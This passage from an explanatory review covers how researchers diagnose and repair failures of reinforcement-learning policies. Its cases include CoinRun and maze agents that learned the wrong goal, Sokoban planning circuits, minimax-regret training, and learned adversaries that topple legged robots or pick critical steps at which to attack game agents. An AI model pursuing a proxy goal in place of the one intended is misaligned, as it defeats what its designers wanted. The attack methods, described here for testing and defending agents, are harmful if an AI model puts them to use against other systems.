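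The critic, which estimates the future return, had learned to assign a high value to being at the wall at the end of the level. Across 950 images, its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no measurable difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall. The actor went right regardless, so correcting the critic would not necessarily correct the agent.

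### The corner where the cheese used to be

In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a randomly generated maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region at the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but the agents still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

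In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the network of one of these agents, which had been trained in mazes where the cheese was always within a five-by-five region. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. They ran the agent in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside that region. Each maze had a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so it didn't simply ignore the cheese.

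Always predicting "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to three features of each maze: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two points. It was right on 82.4 per cent of the mazes held back for testing, which is nearly two fifths fewer errors than always predicting "cheese". The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the three features was larger. Leaving out the distance to the corner lowered accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one point.

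The last feature is surprising because these mazes have no loops. Only one direct route leads to the cheese, so an efficient agent's choices would depend on the number of steps rather than the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that seeing the cheese nearby attracts the agent.

A regression measures only association, and the three distances are related. In one example, Mini and colleagues compared layouts with a short and a long route to the cheese while keeping the two straight-line distances fixed. The agent was far less likely to pursue the cheese when the route was long. This is better evidence than the regression that the number of steps matters, but Mini and colleagues are less sure whether the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese does.

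### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at the activations with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels that were active near the cheese. Like a successful probe, this shows that information about the cheese's location is present, but not that the policy uses it.

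They then resampled the 11 channels, replacing their activations when the agent stood at a decision square in one maze with their activations from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behavior. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved.

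Across 200 mazes, the most probable action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. This difference is evidence that the policy uses the cheese position stored in these channels. The 40 per cent figure need not be close to 100 per cent, because two cheese positions can require the same first step. The 11 per cent figure shows that the channels also carry something else that affects the choice.

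A separate test included a control. In 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square, and repeated the measurement with 11 other channels chosen at random:

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

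Only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the cheese was elsewhere, which supports the explanation. The effects are small, perhaps partly because most squares are in corridors, where the agent has few choices. Mini and colleagues describe the result as somewhat weaker than they expected.

### Steering with one activation

If the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, writing a false position into them should redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid point corresponding to a chosen square, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It sometimes ignored the edit, particularly if the chosen square was far from the route to the top-right corner, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

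To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated, for each target square,

P = (π(a₁|s₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(a_t|s_t))^(1/t)

the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t moves on the direct route. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The gain looks small, but it compounds. If every move on a ten-step route had these probabilities, the chance of walking straight to the target would rise from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent.

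Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find. This is likely, since real cheese can affect every channel from the first layer on, whereas the edit changes only 11 channels at one layer. But part of the gap may be because the edit writes a single number into each channel instead of the pattern that real cheese would produce. Copying the full pattern of all 11 channels from a run with cheese at the target would help separate the two causes.

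The channels are thus sufficient to redirect the agent in many cases, but the cheese probably affects it through other routes too. Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to pursue the cheese, and the agent often behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. Adding it might have corrected the misgeneralization by making the agent pursue the cheese more reliably, but it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting that vector did not keep the agent away.

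Both vectors could therefore make the original failure worse, but neither fixed it. If the cheese vector mainly signals that there is cheese at a certain place, adding a second copy may give the network no new information.

### Whether the CoinRun network represents the coin

Two years before Langosco and colleagues' paper appeared, researchers at OpenAI had examined a network trained on ordinary CoinRun. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, wanted to know which objects the network recognised and how each affected its estimate of success. They wrote the estimate as V(x) = F(A(x)), where A(x) is the set of activations that image x produces in the third of five convolutional layers. They then divided the estimate among those activations:

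attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The method raises all activations gradually from zero and records how much each contributes on the way. The contributions add up to V(x) − F(0).

Grouping channels with similar attributions produced features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and agents or enemies moving right. These features helped explain some errors. The estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single frame because a yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. In one failed level, the agent jumped into a buzzsaw because an enemy had briefly hidden it and the network has no memory.

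Hilton and colleagues tested two of the features by editing the network. If v is the direction of a feature among the activations, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. They built P into the weights of the next layer and ran each edited network on 10,000 levels. If they had understood the features correctly, each edit should cause collisions with one kind of object only. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause:

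| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The predictions largely held. The rise in collisions with right-moving enemies is not necessarily a flaw, because enemies can turn around. Removing the buzzsaw feature did only about 39 per cent as much harm as making buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the edit raised this to at most about 50 per cent before other abilities suffered. The network therefore had other ways to detect buzzsaws, and researchers had found only part of a redundant mechanism, as in the maze.

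The researchers correctly predicted the failures that these edits caused, but the edits did not repair any failures. Hilton and colleagues end by asking whether editing can ever improve a network or only damage it.

The analysis also did not predict what the agent would do if the coin were moved. A reader who saw that a coin feature raised the estimate of success might have expected the agent to go after coins. When Langosco's team ran the same published network in levels with moved coins, the agent too ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. Those levels came from a slightly different version of the game that does not display the agent's speed, so the coin's position was not the only change.

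Hilton and colleagues had, however, noticed an ambiguity in how the network could use coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 points there, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and training would not distinguish between these solutions. They mentioned this to explain why some attributions had an unexpected sign.

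In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a misgeneralizing CoinRun agent request moves from an expert, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. When the agent asked for help based on its uncertainty, it did so mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Every method of deciding when to ask improved the score, but asking at random times did better than asking based on uncertainty and about as well as asking when observations were unusual.

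To test how well such requests could work, Trinh and colleagues trained two switches directly on the levels with moved coins. At every step, each switch gave control to either the agent or the expert. One received the screen as input, and the other received only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. The first switch used the expert in 11.4 per cent of steps when a coin was visible and never when none was. The second used the expert in 6.1 per cent of steps with a visible coin and 13.4 per cent without, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

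The inference is indirect because many of the moved coins lay on ledges, where calling the expert earns a high reward. The second switch may therefore have learned this strategy even if some information about the coin was available. Training a probe to detect the coin from the activations would be a more direct test. The finding doesn't contradict Hilton and colleagues, who studied a different network and found their coin feature at an earlier layer. A network could detect the coin early and discard the information before choosing a move. Probing every layer of one network would show whether it does this.

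The maze agent does keep track of its goal, probably because its cheese moved within a five-by-five region during training, so finding the cheese helped it earn the reward. The CoinRun agent's coin, by contrast, never moved relative to the end of the level. Consistent with this explanation, Mini and colleagues report that agents whose cheese had stayed within a one-by-one or two-by-two region did not pursue cheese outside the top-right part of the maze.

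### A preference for yellow

Langosco and colleagues also tested which of two visible cues an agent would follow. They trained it to reach a yellow line placed anywhere in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which suggests a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a less interesting possible cause in the images. When the game shrinks each frame to the size the network receives, lines vanish about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The researchers redrew the objects so that both stayed visible and cut training from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They could then train more than 1,000 agents, many of which differed only in their random seed.

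Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers made the line green, many agents chose the line, but others trained in exactly the same way chose the gem. This seems to happen because a computer stores each image as a red, a green and a blue grid, and yellow is bright in both red and green. To an agent that has learned to use only the green grid, a green line on a black background looks exactly like the yellow line in training, and a red line is invisible. An agent that uses only the red grid has the opposite preference. Both find the yellow line equally well, so the reward doesn't favour either.

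On black backgrounds, about half the agents chose a red line over a green one, and the rest chose the green. This choice accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. That supports the colour-grid explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the objects and the seeds but didn't intervene inside the networks. Holding one colour grid constant while an agent plays would be a simple further test.

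The study also shows that an explanation of one trained network may be wrong for another. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one skilled agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar design with more combinations of colour and shape. Its mazes contain a goal in one of three colours and four shapes, and some also contain a distractor that never affects the reward.

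### A planner inside a Sokoban network

Researchers have so far explained the maze and CoinRun networks only in part. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained considerably more of a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned through ordinary reinforcement learning, and nobody programmed it to plan. It has three recurrent convolutional layers with 32 channels each, and runs through all three layers three times before each move.

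Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels, which store future moves. The simplest path channels each represent one direction. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right when it reaches that square. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions.

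To test this labelling, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current screen. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the share by 41.3 per cent. Long-term plans therefore depend mostly on the path channels.

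They also rewrote the channels to make the agent take a different action. This succeeded in 86.3 per cent of cases for the channels that store box moves and 53.2 per cent for those that store the agent's moves. The second figure is lower partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. For channels that hold only the next action, the success rate was almost 99 per cent or higher. Earlier researchers had used probes to find the plan. Intervening along the probes' directions worked less often, in 82.5 per cent of cases for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the agent. The probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

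The weights show how the network builds a plan. A kernel is a small grid of weights in a convolutional layer. Some of the network's kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels, copy the activation in a path channel to the next square in that channel's direction, extending the path by one step. Some extend paths forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets until the two meet. Weaker kernels add turns. At a wall, the activation becomes negative, and the same kernels carry the negative value back along the path, which erases the path. If two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until one remains.

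The researchers tested several of these steps separately. When they removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good paths both stayed active. When they made the negative values positive, the neighbouring part of the plan survived in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. In one level, the network then tried to plan a route straight through a wall.

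This account also predicted from the kernels that the network would choose whichever of two routes connected first, even if it was the longer one. A good player should choose the shorter route, because the reward falls slightly with every step. The shorter route normally connects first, because both grow at the same speed. Taufeeque and colleagues drew two partial routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long in total and one 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter.

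Their analysis also led to a repair. The network had trained on 10-by-10 levels and solved one zig-zag design up to 15 by 15, but failed on anything larger because the activations in the path channels faded as the path grew. If each extension keeps 80 per cent of the activation, only about 0.1 per cent is left after 30 squares. Making every extension 1.2 times as strong would raise the share kept at each step to 96 per cent, leaving 29 per cent after 30 squares. At 1.4 times, the activation would grow by 12 per cent per square and soon swamp everything else.

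Multiplying the kernels that maintain the network's memory by 1.2 had much the same effect. Without retraining, the network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and levels of another design up to 40 by 40, but it still failed on much larger ones. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports the repair at 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, so the explanation doesn't fully account for the repair.

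Unlike the edits to the maze and CoinRun networks, this edit improved the agent by acting on the cause the researchers had identified. But the agent was pursuing the right goal, putting boxes on targets, and failed for lack of skill, so the repair doesn't show that a similar edit could correct a wrong goal.

Four networks trained from other seeds had similar channels and kernels, so the overall account is more likely to hold for other networks than most accounts of this kind. It is still incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan needlessly.

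Failures are easier to diagnose when the policy is readable from the start. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning. The author applied it to a grid world where the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the policy solved this layout without having learned to reach the goal in general. Reading the policy revealed the likely failure without a test in a changed environment, but the task was far simpler than CoinRun.

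### Training on levels that separate the goals

Changing the training levels has done more to prevent goal misgeneralization than editing networks. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels largely prevented it, but a designer who doesn't suspect the problem won't know which levels to add. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied whether training can find such levels automatically.

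They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is perfect for the wrong goal does badly on it when scored on the right one. In the maze, these are mostly levels with the cheese away from the corner. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels is distinguishing. A policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 0.01 and training can stop at any policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best, it may stop at this one. If 90 per cent of the levels the policy meets after training are distinguishing, and it can lose more than 0.5 on each, its average loss there can exceed 0.45. The theorem shows that such a policy can meet the training criterion, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

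The alternative is to judge a policy by its worst level. For a policy π and a level θ, regret is

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the simplest case, the policy sees the whole level, so an ideal policy has zero regret everywhere. Any policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it may meet later. It can't ignore the cheese, however rarely the cheese leaves the corner in ordinary training.

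Regret is a better measure for this purpose than low return, because an adversary that only minimises return can pick levels that no policy can solve. Every policy has zero regret on such levels.

In practice, an adversary stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on those. A more flexible version, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels in three grid worlds. The first was the maze with cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the agent had to collect keys and open chests. Langosco and colleagues had found that in this kind of task, agents trained with few keys kept collecting keys they didn't need when keys were plentiful.

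With ordinary training, distinguishing levels had to make up about 10 per cent of the training levels in the corner maze and the key game, and about 1 per cent with the dish. In the corner maze, every version of regret-based training succeeded at 1 per cent, and some succeeded at lower percentages. The adversaries usually selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mixture, as the explanation predicts.

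This approach is weakest at estimating regret, because the best possible return is rarely known during training. In practice, the highest return the agent has achieved on a level is used instead. In the key game, an agent seldom achieves a high return on a distinguishing level by chance, so the estimate missed those levels and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues supplied the exact best return, ACCEL succeeded in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was a distinguishing level.

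Without any levels that placed the cheese elsewhere, the method succeeded only if its random changes could create them. The designer must therefore provide a way to generate such levels and a reward that is correct on them. For the agent trained on yellow lines, the designer must decide in advance whether a red line or a yellow gem should count as the goal.

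## Tracing a failure to particular moments and actions

Taufeeque and colleagues needed the Sokoban network's weights to explain how it plans. An analyst who treats a policy as a black box can't look for path channels, but can still run the policy, intervene at particular moments and see whether the episode fails.

### Learned attacks on four-legged robots

Good walking controllers rarely fail in ordinary tests, so researchers have to search for their failures. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries to make ANYmal, a four-legged robot, fall under two neural controllers. One was a simple policy that can't sense the terrain. The other, developed by Takahiro Miki and colleagues, had guided ANYmal through caves and tunnels for the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition.

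The adversary is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It receives a penalty for every step the robot stays up and a small reward when the robot tilts, shakes or overloads its joints. When Shi and colleagues instead rewarded the adversary for lowering the controller's own reward, it never made the robot fall. They suggest that it learned only to make the robot walk badly. They also penalised large weights in the adversary's network, because otherwise its attacks jumped between extremes, unlike real sensor errors.

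Against Miki's controller, the adversary could command speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second and turns of up to 0.5 radians per second, add an error of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and push the robot's feet with up to 15 newtons. No single kind of interference made the robot fall, but any two together did. The researchers couldn't reproduce the pushes on the real robot, but it fell under bad commands combined with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees. It didn't fall when the errors were limited to 2 degrees, and the simulation gave the same results. The attack is plausible, since the robot's orientation estimate can be off by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor.

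Random testing missed such failures. Shi and colleagues ran the simple controller through four standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 newtons in each direction, and the robot did not fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, under the same force limit, made it fall every time. In another test, 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. Three succeeded. The fastest took 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds for an adversary restricted to roughly what a person could see and do.

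Shi and colleagues argue that random disturbances rarely form the particular sequence that causes a fall. As evidence, they trained a controller with random pushes of up to 100 newtons. It withstood stronger pushes than a controller trained without random pushes, but a learned adversary limited to 100 newtons still made it fall.

They then retrained Miki's controller, replacing the random disturbances with the learned adversary 5 per cent of the time. New adversaries could not make the retrained controller fall in simulation or on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot followed its speed commands about as accurately as before.

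The retrained controller therefore withstood an adaptive attack. But each adversary tends to settle on one way of toppling the robot, so a few failed attempts don't rule out other ways. The adversaries also didn't interfere with the controller's 208 measurements of terrain height.

Another experiment shows that retraining a controller against one attack can leave the underlying weakness only partly fixed. Shi and colleagues trained the simple controller with pushes from the front and back but none from the side, so they knew what its training lacked. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted leftward pushes, but a second adversary toppled it by pushing it to the right. It became much better at resisting both only after another round of retraining.

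### Reducing an episode to a single cause

A successful attack shows that a controller can fail, but not which parts of the attack mattered. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studies this by adding a small random shift δA to each action before the simulator carries it out. This is repeated over many episodes, and each episode's total reward Y is recorded.

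An episode of 200 steps contains hundreds of states and actions, too many for a readable causal diagram. The method compresses them into one number Z, the proposed cause of success or failure, and assumes a very simple relationship:

Z = W₁ + ω(i), Y = αZ + W₀

Here i is the full list of shifts in an episode, ω(i) is their combined effect on Z, α is how strongly Z affects the reward, and W₁ and W₀ are random noise. A second function, τ, calculates Z from the states and actions that occurred. The method has to learn τ, ω and α.

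Suppose an episode has two actions, which don't affect each other, and its reward is 2A₁ − A₂ plus noise. A good summary is Z = 2A₁ − A₂, with ω(i) = 2i₁ − i₂. Raising A₁ by 1 raises both Z and the reward by 2, and so does lowering A₂ by 2. If the summary were A₂ alone, shifting A₁ would change the reward without changing Z, so the small model would be wrong.

This requirement is called interventional consistency. An analyst can shift the actions in the full simulation and then summarise the result, or summarise the shifts first and put them into the small model. Both routes should give the same distribution of Y and Z. The training objective measures how far they differ, averaged over the random shifts:

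L = E over i of D( P_simulation(Y, Z | i) ‖ P_small model(Y, Z | ω(i)) )

where D compares the means and variances of the two distributions. Kekić and colleagues add a penalty that keeps Z close to a bell curve, since a flexible τ can otherwise meet the objective with a strange, many-peaked summary. For the control tasks, they build τ and ω by adding up separate contributions from each variable at each time step, so that they can plot the result as a heat map.

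The random shifts are what justify a causal reading. A pendulum controller may apply a large torque mainly when the pendulum is already falling. In ordinary recordings, large torques would then go with low rewards even if they helped. A random shift has no connection with the pendulum's position, so

E[Y | δA = d] = E[Y | do(δA = d)]

and any difference in average reward between two sets of shifts must come from the shifts themselves. The result applies only to actions close to the policy's usual ones, because Kekić and colleagues kept the shifts small enough not to change its behaviour much.

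The states should be interpreted more cautiously because the experiments did not shift them directly. Kekić and colleagues proved that an exact summary is unique, apart from its scale and starting point, for a class of models with additive noise. But the theorem assumes shifts of every size to every variable in the summary, including the states. In practice, the method shifts only actions, a finite number of times, and finds an approximate summary. Kekić and colleagues conjecture that many different summaries can fit their main objective when the shifts don't cover the whole range. The method did find the right answer in tests on ten artificial models where the answer was known.

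### A lopsided pendulum and a mistimed swing

Kekić and colleagues first applied the method to two policies for swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there. For each policy, they drew 100,000 sets of shifts to the first 75 actions and ran 100 episodes with each set. The target was the reward from the remaining 125 steps.

The first policy did better when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left and swung anticlockwise, although nothing in the task favours either side. A direct comparison of episodes from the two starting areas confirmed the bias. Because the simulator chooses the starting position at random, the comparison also supports the view that the starting position caused the difference in performance. An earlier version of the method, limited to linear functions, had missed the pattern.

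The second policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then drove it through a full turn to get it back up. The learned ω showed that a more negative torque would have raised the reward. This explanation is more useful than a list of important moments because it includes the direction of the correction. However, Kekić and colleagues don't report retraining the policy to make that correction.

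They also studied a simulated robot arm, driven by artificial muscles, that returns table tennis balls. The arm tended to earn high rewards when it swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low rewards when it swung forward too early. It also did worse with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. Among 400 missed balls, more passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the outer side, which fits the learned pattern. But such balls may be hard for any arm to reach, so this finding does not necessarily mean that the policy is flawed.

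### Scoring the importance of time steps

Other methods identify only which steps matter. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) collects episodes from a trained agent and fits a second model that predicts the final result from the states and actions. A recurrent network encodes each step, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar inputs lead to similar outputs, captures similarities between steps and between episodes. The last stage is a linear regression with one weight per time step, where a large weight marks a step as important.

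These weights come from recordings, so they describe associations. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, where the agent missed the ball. The agent was already out of position by then, so the mistake that lost it the point may have come earlier.

Guo and colleagues therefore tested the scores with an intervention. They replayed an episode up to its longest run of important steps, made the agent act at random during that run, and let it finish the game. If the run takes up a fraction p_l of the episode and changes the result by a fraction p_d of the largest possible change, the score is

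log p_l − log p_d

and lower is better. For example, a run covering 10 per cent of an episode that changes the result by half the maximum scores log 0.2, or about −1.6. EDGE scored better than the alternatives in all three games that they report in detail.

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network that decides at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. The network must do this in at least a set share of steps while keeping the total reward as close as possible to the original. The steps it leaves alone are the critical ones. In Pong, for example, the agent can move at random while the ball travels away from it, but not when the ball is about to reach its paddle. The method can go wrong if one random action raises the reward and another lowers it by the same amount, because the two effects cancel out in the total.

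Both teams used these scores to repair policies. Guo and colleagues replayed each lost game ten times with random actions at five consecutive critical steps. When the agent won a replay, they stored those actions in a table for it to use in nearly identical states. This raised the win rate by 2.8 percentage points in Pong, 2.9 in You Shall Not Pass and 1.2 in Kick and Defend. Cheng and colleagues instead returned the agent to the start of the critical steps and continued its training from there.

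Guo and colleagues had more success with a runner in You Shall Not Pass that was losing to an adversarial policy. Gleave and colleagues had already shown that hiding the adversary from the runner throughout the game protects the runner but makes it worse against normal opponents. Guo and colleagues hid the adversary only at the steps that EDGE marked as critical in lost games, and the runner's win rate rose by 35 points. Hiding it at steps chosen by four other methods raised the win rate by 9 to 25 points, so the timing probably matters. The test used the existing adversary, and a new one could learn to attack at other steps.

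### The same scores as a guide for attackers

A list of moments at which an agent must act well is also a list of moments to attack. Lin and colleagues had timed their attacks on single frames by how strongly the agent preferred one action, whereas these scores estimate how much each moment affects the result. Cheng and colleagues compared both uses. The attacker made the agent act at random at 10 per cent of its steps, chosen by EDGE or StateMask. The table gives the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points:

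| Game | Attack using EDGE | Attack using StateMask | Repair using EDGE | Repair using StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −84.9 | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| You Shall Not Pass | −2.6 | −35.9 | +0.1 | +2.4 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −35.4 | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −0.3 | −29.9 | 0.0 | +0.5 |

The attacks change the agents' performance far more than the repairs do, partly because some of these agents already won most of their games and had little room to improve. The scores are also more useful for attacks than for repairs. If a random action at some step lowers the reward, the policy was probably acting well there, so that step doesn't need repair. Repair is also harder because a developer has to find a better action than the policy's, whereas almost any other action is enough for an attack.

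The quality of the scores also depends on the data and the setting. EDGE's attack in You Shall Not Pass reduced the agent's performance by 35 points in Guo and colleagues' own experiment, which used 30 fixed steps, but by less than 3 in Cheng and colleagues' version. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that methods fitted to recorded episodes have limited ability to judge states absent from those episodes.

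Some researchers attack their own agents in this way to find faults before anyone else does. *xSRL* (2024) summarises 500 episodes as a graph and uses the graph to find the states where safety is most at risk. It then forces the agent to take an adversary's actions in those states.

Jiang and colleagues built critical moments into the attack itself. They trained a network to choose a limited number of steps at which a random action by the victim would lower its return the most. As a control, they disrupted the same number of steps chosen at random. They then gave their adversarial policy, which can only move its own body or vehicle, an extra reward for changing the victim's actions at critical moments while barely changing what it observes. The first three columns of figures show how often the victim failed, and the last shows how often the adversarial policy succeeded without and with this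 extra training:

| Environment | No disruption | Random steps | Critical steps | Adversarial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 65% | 68% | 88% | 60% → 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52% | 57% | 79% | 80% → 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 48% | 51% | 83% | 87% → 91% |
| Motorway merging | 43% | 47% | 72% | 53% → 60% |
| Motorway exit | 39% | 45% | 70% | 51% → 55% |
| Motorway cut-in | 41% | 46% | 68% | 51% → 54% |

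The random control makes this strong evidence that the chosen steps matter. But knowing them is much more useful to an attacker who can overwrite the victim's actions than to one who can only influence them. The extra training added 3 to 7 points to Jiang and colleagues' attack and similar amounts to two older attacks that started from lower success rates. Most of the improvement in their attack therefore came from the reward function that the language model wrote.

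### Finding the first agent to fail

When several agents work as a team, an analyst must also find out which of them failed first, because the first agent to behave strangely may only be reacting to a teammate. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, propose a two-stage method. Unlike the other methods in this section, it needs gradients from the agents' networks, but it doesn't try to interpret their internals.

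The first stage watches each agent for signs that its policy has become unstable. It adds a small change η to the agent's observation o and measures

J(o + η) − [J(o) + ∇J(o) · η]

where J is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to its preferred action. The part in brackets is what J would be if the policy responded in a straight line. If this predicts a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 but J actually rises to 0.30, the difference is 0.18. A large difference means that small changes in the observation can have a disproportionate effect on the policy. The method flags an agent when this value goes well beyond its range in fault-free episodes, and the first agent flagged becomes the suspect.

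This can point to the wrong agent. A faulty agent may drift only slightly and stay below its own threshold, while a teammate in a delicate position reacts strongly and crosses its threshold first. The second stage therefore uses a critic whose estimates take the whole team's actions into account. For agents i and j, it calculates

D = gᵀHg

where g is the slope and H the curvature of agent i's estimated loss as agent j's action changes. With a single number as the action, D is the slope squared times the curvature. If the slope is 0.5 and the curvature 0.4, a deviation of 1 by agent j costs agent i 0.5 + 0.2, or 0.7. If the curvature is −0.4, it costs only 0.3. A positive D therefore means that agent i's situation amplifies the deviation, and a negative one that it dampens it.

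The method starts from the suspect and looks for the teammate whose unusual behaviour coincided most with amplifying moments just before the alarm. It then repeats the search from that teammate until it finds no further source. In one five-agent episode, Shefin and colleagues attacked agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. Agent 1 set off the first alarm at step 7, but the second stage correctly traced the failure to agent 3.

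They tested the method in Simple Spread, where agents must spread out to cover a set of landmarks, and in a StarCraft II battle between two teams of three. In each episode, they forced one agent to take its worst actions, so they knew the right answer. The agents came from two training algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO:

| Task | Algorithm | First alarm correct | Misleading alarms corrected | Correct after both stages |
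|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft II | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft II | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

The first alarm is usually right, so the second stage has few cases to correct. In StarCraft II with MADDPG, correcting 70.8 per cent of all the errors would have raised accuracy to about 95 per cent, but the actual figure was 88.2. The second stage may have overturned some correct answers, or it may be unable to correct some kinds of error.

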